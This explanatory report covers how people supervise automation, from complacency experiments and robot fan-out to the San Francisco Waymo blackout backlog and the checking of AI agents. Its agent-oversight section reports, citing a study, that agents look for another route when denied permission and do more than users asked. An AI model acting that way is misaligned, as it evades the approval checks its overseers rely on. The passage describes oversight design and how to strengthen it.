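| Watching uses up attention | People do worse | Shorten the watch or simplify the display |
| People stop expecting faults | Little change unless faults become more common | Show the watcher faults more often |

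Bainbridge warned that making the computer fail on purpose to keep people alert would make them stop trusting it. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only gave them more work.

Young (2021) later questioned his own theory in *In search of the redline*, suggesting that it, and perhaps underload in general, may apply only to automation. If low demand alone caused the problem, people doing easy manual jobs should have it too. If only people who watch machines have it, trust in the machine or the lack of an up-to-date picture of the situation may explain more than a loss of capacity.

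### Watching while doing other work

People can also miss failures when they have plenty to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a target, managed fuel and supervised an automated system that monitored gauges. The system's reliability either stayed constant or changed every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability was constant than if it changed.

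*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to be an earlier, more detailed report of the main experiment, which had 24 participants. A gauge malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block. The automation corrected 14 (87.5%) when its reliability was high and nine (56%) when it was low. Participants had ten seconds to notice each malfunction the automation did not correct and press a key.

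Half of the constant group always had the reliable version and half always had the unreliable one, while the variable group alternated between them. Both groups therefore had to catch an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block, so the variable group didn't do better just because it had more practice. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching over 80% of the malfunctions, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low.

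The researchers then switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group, although both had done equally well at manual monitoring during training.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who only had to monitor the automation detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied, so they could evidently see the failures. When participants also had two other tasks that needed constant corrections, they had to choose where to look, and could easily neglect a gauge that the automation usually handled. The 1992 report's instructions to focus on those two tasks while still supervising the automation probably encouraged this neglect.

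In the 1992 experiment, the people with the least to do performed best, but the automation failed between two and seven times every ten minutes. A plant operator might wait months for a failure, so good performance in the simulation doesn't show that the operator would notice one. The result therefore needn't contradict the research on vigilance.

Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the difference between the groups to people's tendency to form an opinion of a device early and keep it if the device always behaves the same way. The variable group had a reason to keep checking because the device's reliability changed.

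By Moray's standard, these missed failures don't prove complacency on their own. The most troubling result is that people in the constant group did about as badly with the unreliable automation as with the reliable one. The unreliable version left them seven failures to catch per block instead of two, so under the square-root rule, they should have looked almost twice as often and caught a larger share. However, each version probably had only about six participants, too few to rule out a real difference between the two.

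While the automation works, a manager who looks only at the combined results could easily miss a supervisor's complacency. Suppose the automation catches 87.5% of malfunctions and an attentive supervisor catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 97.5%. A complacent supervisor who catches only 40% of the rest brings the total to 92.5%, which may still look good. If the automation then fails completely and the supervisors' detection rates stay the same, the attentive one catches 80% of all malfunctions and the complacent one 40%.

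Both experts and beginners become complacent when using automation, and simple practice doesn't seem to overcome it, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

### Drivers with partly automated cars

Partly automated cars combine the idle case and the busy one. The car steers and controls its speed in some conditions, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. With less driving to do, the driver has time for other things.

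Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. They found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving. When the automation was on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as texting or using the radio.

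The workload result fits poorly with the idea that automation leaves drivers underloaded, but an average can hide differences between studies. Vasta and Biondi describe one study in which workload fell and another in which it rose, perhaps because supervising the car for a long time was demanding. Questionnaires, heart measurements and reaction tests also often give conflicting results about how hard someone is working.

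A driver supervising automation can have the same total workload as one driving manually and still pay less attention to the road. Suppose manual driving takes 60% of a driver's attention, while supervising the car takes 35% and the driver uses another 25% to read messages. The total is still 60%, but only 35% goes to the road. Telling this driver to stay busy would make things worse, because the driver is already busy with the wrong task.

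These results don't show how well drivers take over, because Vasta and Biondi left out studies of takeovers alone. Their search covered articles from 2010 to May 2024, so some of the cars and simulators are older than the systems now on sale. But a driver who is looking at a phone when the car makes a mistake has less time to respond, even if rested and capable.

### When the automation also chooses the action

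Automation can do more or less of a job. Hospital software might point out an abnormal heart trace, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a drug, or give the drug through an automatic pump. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared systems that did different amounts of the work. It rated the relationship between the amount of automation and each measure on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the measure always rose as automation increased.

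More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51), but with worse performance when people had to take over after the automation failed completely (−0.34). People also knew less about what was happening (−0.29). Workload tended to fall (−0.24), but this result was not quite statistically significant. Only about half of the experiments tested a complete failure, so there is less evidence on recovery than on routine work.

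The harm was most likely to appear when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. This makes sense, because a doctor has to think about the patient to choose a drug, but not to agree with the software's choice.

Designers might therefore leave the choice to a person when recovery from failure matters most, but they would lose some of the routine benefit. Suppose that automating the choice prevents two errors a month but causes one extra error in every breakdown, and that the system breaks down once a year. Automation is worth having if all errors are equally serious, but not if an error during a breakdown is 50 times as serious as a routine one, because the extra error then outweighs the 24 prevented each year.

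### Changing the automation with the load

Designers usually fix the type and amount of automation in advance. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to this practice. Adaptive automation instead takes on tasks when a person is busy and returns them when the person has time, which in principle should reduce both overload and idleness.

The system needs a way to tell how busy the person is. It can estimate this from the task's demands, as the FAA's sector alerts do, but the same number of aircraft may be easy for one controller and too many for another.

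A system can instead respond to the person's performance, for example by taking over the fuel task when the pilot's tracking gets worse. The help may then come late, because performance has to fall before the system reacts. Performance is also hard to measure when the person is only watching, since there may be no actions to score until something fails.

Physiological signals could reveal strain before performance falls. A higher workload usually raises the heart rate, makes the gaps between heartbeats more regular and widens the pupils, according to Vasta and Biondi. But they caution that other mental or physical states also affect many of these measures. For example, climbing stairs can raise a supervisor's heart rate even when they don't need the automation to take over a task.

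### Brief returns to manual control

Frequent switching could confuse people or make them clumsy each time a task comes back. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in another experiment in their 1992 report, in which 24 young adults did the same three tasks. Three groups of six did everything by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten, and then took it back for ten, and they repeated this cycle four times. A fourth group had no automation.

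People tracked and monitored better while one of their other tasks was automated, though the benefit generally shrank with practice. Their performance showed no lasting loss when they took a task back. But with six people in each group, a modest loss could easily have gone unnoticed, and ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

The switches followed a timetable, so the experiment tested short spells of automation but not whether a system can judge when someone needs help. Even in these short spells, participants stopped following much of what the automation did. They reported only half of the small errors that the researchers had put into the automated tracking, and a quarter of those in the automated fuel task.

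Returning to manual control might also help operators notice more failures after the automation resumes, though this experiment didn't measure that. It would give them practice and an up-to-date picture of the process, and it would interrupt a long run of unchanging automation. A rest might help as well, so a fair test would compare these operators with others who took an ordinary break of the same length.

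### Handing over at the wrong moment

Handing a task to automation takes attention before it saves any. Suppose an operator needs 60 seconds to hand over the task and check the automation's settings, and 90 seconds to take the task back. Suppose also that the automation saves 15 seconds of work a minute, but checking on it takes 5 seconds a minute.

Break-even time = (time to hand over + time to take back) ÷ (time saved per minute − time spent checking per minute)

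Handing the task to the automation is worthwhile only if the busy period lasts longer than 150 ÷ 10, or 15 minutes. If it lasts only ten, the operator would do better to keep the task. Faster handovers help, and so does a gap between the workload at which the automation takes a task and the workload at which it returns it, as with combined positions in a control tower.

The system should also act early. An operator who is busy for 30 seconds of every minute can fit in the 60-second handover within two minutes, but one who is busy for 55 seconds needs 12 minutes, or longer if other tasks are waiting. Asking for consent avoids surprising the operator, but it also gives them a request to read and answer when they have the least time.

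The most dangerous handover is when automation can no longer do a task and returns it to a person. Conditions that cause a machine to fail often make the work hard for people too. Heavy rain, for example, can obscure both a car's cameras and the driver's view of the road. A system that returns the steering at that moment adds a task when the driver's workload is already rising. A driver who has been looking elsewhere also won't know enough about the situation on the road to take over.

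How much a person can do depends on how fast the situation gets worse. Bainbridge distinguished three cases:

| Time available | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| A few seconds, without warning | A reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant |
| Longer, but too short for a diagnosis | Actions that operators have practised often on a realistic simulator, with automatic help if there are too many to do in time |
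| Several minutes without the process getting out of hand | The operator works out what is happening and then shuts the process down |

A designer who relies on a person to respond in the first case is giving them a job nobody can do. Neither more training nor a better measure of workload will solve this.

### From students to professionals

Laboratory tasks could make these problems look larger or smaller than they are in professional work. Volunteers in a simulation have little training and nothing at stake, while an anaesthetist's mistake could kill someone. Professionals also have colleagues, alarms and written procedures. These differences suggest that professionals would do better than the volunteers. But their automation may work for years without a failure, which gives them much more reason to stop checking.

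Sheridan and Hennessy considered experienced participants essential for research on supervisory control. Small laboratory studies are cheaper and easier to control, but they can leave out conditions that matter in a real plant. Attendees at Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop therefore wanted researchers to move back and forth between the laboratory, realistic simulators and real systems.

Jamieson and Skraaning go further in a published reply to another researcher. They doubt that laboratory results can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that are hard to foresee. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from them. If they are right, the results of the 18 experiments may not hold in a nuclear control room.

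The basic mechanism probably also applies to control room operators, who can't look at two screens at once any more than students can. But the size of the effect could easily differ. An extra alarm might remove most of the harm from complacency, or add to it if the alarm is confusing.

Bainbridge's point about lost skill is even harder to study in a laboratory, because a two-hour experiment can't show how years of monitoring affect an expert's skill. Researchers could add hidden faults to working operators' regular simulator sessions and compare operators who often control the process by hand with those who rarely do. They would need to assign the manual practice at random, because operators who choose to practise may already be better.

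Some professionals would probably welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

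## How many automated systems can one person supervise?

An operator who covers several machines can attend to only one at a time. Fan-out, the number one person can serve before some have to wait, depends mainly on how long a machine can run alone and how long each interaction takes. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on robot swarms, credits the idea to Olsen and Goodrich and gives this formula:

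Fan-out = (time left alone + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its fan-out (the number of such robots one person can supervise at once) is (9 + 1) ÷ 1, or ten.

### Why the practical number is lower

The ten-robot estimate assumes that the operator switches instantly from one robot to the next. If it takes 30 seconds to find the next robot and work out what it has been doing, each interaction takes a minute and a half, and fan-out falls from ten to seven.

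Some designers already count the time a supervisor needs to regain awareness. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drone fleets, added five seconds for this to the 33 seconds that pilots spent flying a drone by hand. Each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. About half of these interactions were take-offs, which took five seconds, and the rest took 38 to 51 seconds. These figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones.

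The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. In practice, two may need help at once, and a few minutes later the operator may have nothing to do. The table shows what happens when the nine minutes alone and the one minute of attention are averages and both times vary randomly.

| Robots per operator | Average wait before help | Robots working at any moment | Operator's utilisation |
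|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 seconds | 4.3 | 48% |
| 10 | 2 minutes | 7.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 5 minutes 18 seconds | 8.8 | 98% |

Going from five robots to ten adds about three working robots, but going from ten to fifteen adds only one. Olsen and Wood found a similar levelling-off in user studies with simulated robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), returns diminished after about eight robots, though the researchers thought this number depended heavily on the task. Queueing alone could produce such a plateau, even if operators never became tired or confused.

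*Plan or not* (2014), an urban search-and-rescue experiment, reported a fan-out of 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it couldn't. The robot would take up about 43% of a person's time in the first case and about 60% in the second, so one person could manage two robots that plan for themselves but only one that doesn't.

*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested the trade-off with robots moving among cluttered objects. One person guided either a single robot or four at once. Guiding four could cut the operator's time for 20 tasks from 100 minutes to 25 in the worst case. But the robots spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the operator, took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often. Whether the time saved is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure could do, which is far more for a car on a level crossing than for a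 warehouse robot that drops a box.

### Why delays rise so quickly

Machines can be left waiting for help even when their operator is free most of the time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that ten robots learning manual tasks would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages put no limit on how many robots might ask for help at once or how long they would wait.

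Suppose that one operator answers requests that take a minute on average, so the most they can answer is 60 an hour. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average delay, including the time spent answering, is:

Average delay in hours = 1 ÷ (60 − requests per hour)

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 45 | 75% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
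| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 66 | More than the operator can handle | Grows without limit |

When requests arrive at 54 an hour, three more an hour double the delay. At 66 an hour, the backlog grows by at least six requests an hour for as long as that rate continues. Making the time each request takes more uniform would shorten the delay at 54 an hour, to five and a half minutes if each took exactly one minute, but it would not help at 66.

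Large teams cope much better with ordinary random variation in workload. If 20 operators share one queue and are busy 90% of the time, a request waits about 17 seconds on average, compared with nine minutes for one equally busy operator working alone. This is a good reason for companies to pool their remote staff. The short delays on almost every day of the year also make it tempting to run the pool close to capacity.

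### When every machine asks at once

A team of 20 can answer 1,200 one-minute requests an hour. Suppose it normally gets 600, but in one hour it gets 1,800. At the end of that hour 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait half an hour. When arrivals return to 600 an hour, the team can answer 600 extra requests an hour, so it needs another hour to clear the backlog.

A daily average hides this problem. Even on the day of the surge, answering requests would take only 54% of the team's time over 24 hours, so a manager who looked only at that figure might conclude that the team had too many people.

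The calculation is also optimistic, because stopped machines can create more work. If robotaxis waiting for help block other robotaxis, requests might fall only to 1,000 an hour after the surge, and the backlog would take three hours to clear instead of one. Rudolph and Repenning modelled the same kind of feedback in overloaded teams.

A surge like this is very unlikely if each machine's need for help is independent of the others'. Suppose the normal 600 requests an hour come from 1,000 robotaxis, each with a 1% chance of needing help in any minute. More than 20 requests would then arrive in fewer than two minutes out of every thousand, so 20 operators would seem to be more than enough. But if a power cut leaves half the cars needing help in the same minute, the whole team has 25 minutes of work. The staffing calculation fails because it treats 500 requests with a shared cause as independent,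 and a longer record of ordinary days would not correct that.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

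Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account of the power cut. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

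Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. These figures come from Waymo and appear in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city transport agency's filing to a state regulator. A summary of a later city hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. Waymo told the regulator that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on, and that staff retrieved the car by hand in the rest. The city doesn't know how long the stops lasted, because Waymo asked the regulator to keep the details confidential.

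Some of the stops delayed emergency crews. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, and firefighters had to move a third to make room for crews at the burning substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call, while receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

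SFMTA cautions that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday, but staff were too busy to record everything.

At the hearing, held by a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026, the city and Waymo gave different accounts of how the trouble began. The head of the city's emergency department said problems with the cars started almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A Waymo product director said the cars handled the early stages of the blackout, but requests overloaded the system as it continued into the evening. The records partly support both accounts. Dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 pm, but incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm.

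By then Waymo had suspended its service, at about 5:55 pm. This stopped new trips but couldn't remove cars that were already stuck. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company had not paused sooner because its protocol was to let passengers finish their journeys. That makes sense when a single car has a problem, but in a citywide blackout every extra trip was likely to take a car through more dark signals.

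### Was Waymo short of staff?

A shortage of remote staff doesn't fully explain the backlog. Waymo has not said how many people were on duty that night, but two months later it had about 70 worldwide. If each of the 7,000 signal crossings had taken one person a minute, 70 people could have handled them all in an hour and 40 minutes. Waymo says its staff normally answer in seconds.

Several things could explain the difference. The requests may have come in a short burst, the same car may have sent repeated requests, and the staff also had other cities to cover. Waymo certifies its agents for particular kinds of request, so some of those on duty may not have been able to help. Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies may have poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many, which can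 cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone would. He called this speculation, and nobody outside Waymo can test it without the times of the requests.

The ambulance's delay also involved a different queue. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 pm to ask Waymo to move the car, and called again at 5:55 pm to ask when a field team would arrive. If the car had to be moved in person, adding remote assistants would not have helped. A company needs enough people to respond to cars' requests for help, answer emergency services and collect vehicles, and a surge can overload all three groups at once.

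Waymo had some warning, because during an emergency in June 2025 city dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo's problem was therefore partly organisational. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, who likewise said that the situation appeared to reflect an "operational management failure".

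### What Waymo has changed

Soon after the blackout, Waymo said it was sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. At the March hearing, it described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing the most important problems. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo would not say how many remote staff it had for each car or when it would increase its capacity.

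A storm tested some of these arrangements again on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing the service around 11 am. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Fewer cars on the road probably meant less disruption, but neither account shows how much less. A flood also tests different abilities from a power cut, because permission to proceed doesn't help a car that can't drive through the water.

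### Three jobs with different ratios

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, but no assistant watches that many. Each one answers a question from one car, then returns to a pool to take the next question from any car. The fleet figure also includes cars that were parked or charging, and the staff figure includes specialists who deal with collisions and the police. The fleet had passed 4,000 by late 2026, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

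Other companies' remote staff may answer questions, monitor vehicles continuously or drive them, and each job produces a different ratio. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road:

| Job | Invented demand | Staff busy at any moment | Cars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Each car asks twice an hour, for 30 seconds | 17 | 60 |
| Continuous monitoring | Each car needs a six-second look every minute | 100 | 10 |
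| Remote driving | A person has to drive 1% of the cars | 10 | 100 |

Remote driving has the highest ratio of cars to people in this example, even though each driver controls only one car. A company that reported 100 cars per person could therefore give much closer attention to the cars that need help than one that reported 60. The figures also leave out spare staff, so the companies would need more people than the table shows. For monitoring, the ratio depends on how often someone must check each car, which depends on how fast a problem could become dangerous.

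The best public information on real companies comes from letters to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven of them in February 2026. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, said its staff can only advise a truck, not steer or brake it. Aurora (2026) also requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway.

Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, but can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training. Zoox told the senator that its staff monitor the fleet but help a car only when it sends a request. Their workload may differ from that of Waymo's assistants, who don't monitor cars, even if both companies had the same number of cars per person.

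All seven companies refused to reveal how often their staff help the cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo treats the exact rate as a trade secret, but said that the rate per mile was falling and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy, because the rate shows how good their software is. But without the number of requests and the time each takes, outsiders can't calculate utilisation, so they can learn little about safety from a staffing ratio.

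Even the average number of requests for help per trip wouldn't show whether Waymo has enough staff for unusual conditions. Waymo sets its staffing from forecasts that use the city, the time of day and the expected number of trips. A power cut changes the number of requests per trip, which a forecast based on ordinary evenings can't predict. It would be more useful to disclose how long cars waited for help during the worst hour of the year.

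### Rules for remote operation

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance of driverless cars when Senator Markey's office published its report in March 2026. Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate the practice, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Some companies already have individual obligations, such as Zoox, whose federal exemption allows it to use remote guidance and sets requirements for training and reporting.

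California went further in April 2026, when it adopted rules that let its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restrict a company's fleet size, or where, how fast or in what weather its cars may drive, when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

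California's provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. At the March hearing, Bilal Mahmood, one of the city's supervisors, compared the 30-second limit he said the law would set with the 50 minutes a dispatcher had spent on the phone. A time limit for emergency calls is easier to enforce than a staffing ratio because it is based on what the fire crew experiences. But a company could meet the limit by answering quickly and still take 40 minutes to move the car.

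Drone rules have traditionally limited how many drones one person may fly at once. The FAA's long-standing rules for small drones set that limit at one unless the agency grants a waiver. A fixed limit is simple to check and protects against overload, but it doesn't account for how much attention the drone needs. The same limit applies to a pilot flying by hand near buildings and to one watching an automatic survey of an empty field.

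San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and to test them in exercises with city agencies. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that companies should have to prove they can handle an earthquake. A useful test would be to send simulated requests from most of the fleet within a few minutes, with some staff unavailable, and measure how long urgent requests wait. The DMV could then limit the fleet to a size at which the company passes.

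### Comparing the remedies

The table roughly compares what a company could do about the surge of 1,800 requests in an hour, assuming the same 20 operators.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reserve operators, who start after 30 minutes | The backlog peaks at 300 and clears 15 minutes after the surge | They have to be trained and available |
| Fewer requests, because cars resolve a third themselves | The team can keep up, with almost nothing to spare | A mistake in the software affects every car |
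| Urgent requests first | 600 requests still wait, but urgent ones get help in seconds | Someone has to know which are urgent |
| Safe waiting places | 600 requests still wait, but the cars don't block the road | Some cars can't reach one |
| A third fewer cars, removed before the surge | The team can keep up, with almost nothing to spare | The company needs a warning and loses income |

Reserve staff are the most flexible remedy because they can help with problems that nobody foresaw. But they are expensive, and they may respond slowly if they rarely have anything to do. Companies could give them other work they can drop immediately, such as reviewing recordings. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add people, transfer work to another centre or offer fewer rides.

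Cutting requests does more for less money when their cause is predictable. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% in 2026, after its cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding things. These figures are shares of the interactions, so they don't show how far the total fell. The risk of cutting requests is that some of them prevent accidents. Removing the check loses little if staff almost always approve what the car was going to do, but if they stop a dangerous move once in every thousand requests, removing it during a blackout with thousands of crossings could let several dangerous moves through.

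Staff can also make mistakes, especially if managers press them to clear a queue. According to Markey's report, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A quick answer therefore isn't always better than none, although there is no sign that this assistant was overloaded.

Putting urgent requests first barely delays the others. With 20 operators, one becomes free about every three seconds, so a request at the front of the queue is answered within seconds. If 60 of the 1,800 requests involve a blocked ambulance or fire engine and go to the front, the average wait for the rest rises from 15 minutes to about 15 and a half. Identifying those 60 is harder, because a car's software may not detect that the car is in an ambulance's way. Emergency dispatchers do know, so their hotline needs its own staff,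 who don't answer requests from cars during a surge.

The other delays are less dangerous if the car has a safe place to wait. A car parked at the kerb can wait an hour without harming anyone. Smith has argued for years that engineering standards should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state, and that a car that just pauses in a traffic lane perhaps should not be called fully self-driving. But in gridlock a car may be unable to reach the kerb, and hundreds of cars looking for a place to stop would soon fill the available spaces.

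The company can reduce the fleet early when it has a forecast, as Waymo did before the November storm. Power cuts and earthquakes come without warning, so the size of the fleet beforehand matters more. A reasonable limit would be the number of cars that could all stop at once without blocking the emergency services, given the staff and waiting places available at the time. It isn't possible to tell from Waymo's average of 43 cars per assistant whether its fleet is within that limit.

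## How closely should people check AI decisions and AI agents?

Many AI systems keep producing work whether or not anyone checks it, unlike a robotaxi that stops and requests help when it needs it. The people responsible therefore have to decide what to check. AI agents make this harder because they act as well as advise. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by running commands and editing files. One person can have several agents working at once.

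### Before, during or after

As with human workers, a person can check an agent's actions before, during or after they happen. Approval beforehand suits actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records, if there aren't too many of them. Live monitoring, with the power to stop the agent, suits work where trouble builds up over minutes, such as an agent slowly overspending a budget. Review afterwards suits large numbers of actions that are easy to reverse, such as edits to a file whose earlier versions are saved.

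Some actions are irreversible and happen too fast or too often for a person to approve each one. If an agent can send 5,000 emails in a minute, only an automatic limit can stop it in time. People can set the limit in advance and review what it blocked. Bainbridge likewise concluded that plant faults need an automatic response when they leave only a few seconds to act.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which rules first block dangerous actions, then allow low-risk ones, and leave the rest for a person to review. Whether an action is low-risk depends on how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it. Developers can also make actions easier to undo. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, suggests having agents save checkpoints so that people can reverse unwanted effects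 instead of having to catch every problem beforehand.

Refusing one action may not stop an agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents are designed to look for another route when denied permission. They can also do more than the user asked while staying within their permissions. A reviewer therefore needs to be able to stop the whole task as well as reject a single command.

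### A rule for choosing what to check

A check is worthwhile if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

Chance of an error × harm the check could still prevent × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of checking

Suppose an AI system drafts a payment that has a 2% chance of containing a $2,000 error, and a reviewer would catch half of such errors. The expected benefit of checking the payment is 0.02 × $2,000 × 0.5, or $20, so the check is worth doing if it takes $4 of the reviewer's time. Once the money has been sent and can't be recovered, the same check is useful only if it prevents later errors.

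The rule changes when reviewers run out of time. Suppose they can do 100 checks a day, and the expected benefit of checking varies evenly from $0 to $20 across the outputs. They do the most valuable checks first. The last column shows the benefit they miss on the unchecked outputs, minus the $4 each check would have cost.

| Outputs per day | Benefit needed to get a check | Share checked | Net benefit missed per day |
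|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | $4 | 80% | $0 |
| 200 | $10 | 50% | $180 |
| 400 | $15 | 25% | $1,210 |

If checking an output has an expected benefit of $12, the company checks it when there are 200 outputs but skips it when there are 400, although the output is just as dangerous. When the number of outputs doubles, the benefit missed by skipping checks rises nearly sevenfold. With 400 outputs, one more check would cost $4 and bring in about $15, so the company should add reviewers or produce less.

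In practice nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and harm to a patient has no obvious price. The rule still helps with ranking.

### Why some checks should be random

Reviewers who check only the outputs with the highest risk scores will miss any kind of error that the score wrongly treats as safe. The lack of reported errors can then make the score look accurate. Reviewers should therefore also check some outputs chosen at random.

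If 1% of outputs contained an error, the chance of finding none in 300 random checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, if no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of checks.

Ten random checks a day would add up to 300 in a month. On the busy day in the table, they would replace ten checks worth about $15 each with ten worth about $8 each, so the audit would cost around $75 a day. That is cheap if the risk score determines what happens to the other 300 outputs.

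The 1% limit assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only half, the limit doubles to 2%. The limit also applies only to the conditions the sample came from, so reviewers need a fresh sample after a software update or a sudden surge in requests. And 1% is far too high for errors that could kill someone. Showing that such errors happen less than once in 100,000 outputs would take about 300,000 checks with no errors found, so random audits can't replace barriers against rare disasters.

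### Breast screening in Sweden

The best test of adjusting human review to an AI risk score comes from breast screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial system gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

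Kohli (2026) reports in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that earlier analyses found AI-supported screening reduced the reading workload by 44%, from 200 readings per 100 women to about 112. They also found that it increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

The number of interval cancers is a stronger test of screening than the number of cancers detected, because some detected cancers might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal result, either between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

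| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a normal result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that the trial met its aim of showing that interval cancers were not more common with AI by more than a set margin. AusDoc claims more than this in its headline. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and by a rough calculation the true difference could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and 21% fewer large tumours, but these figures are based on even fewer cases.

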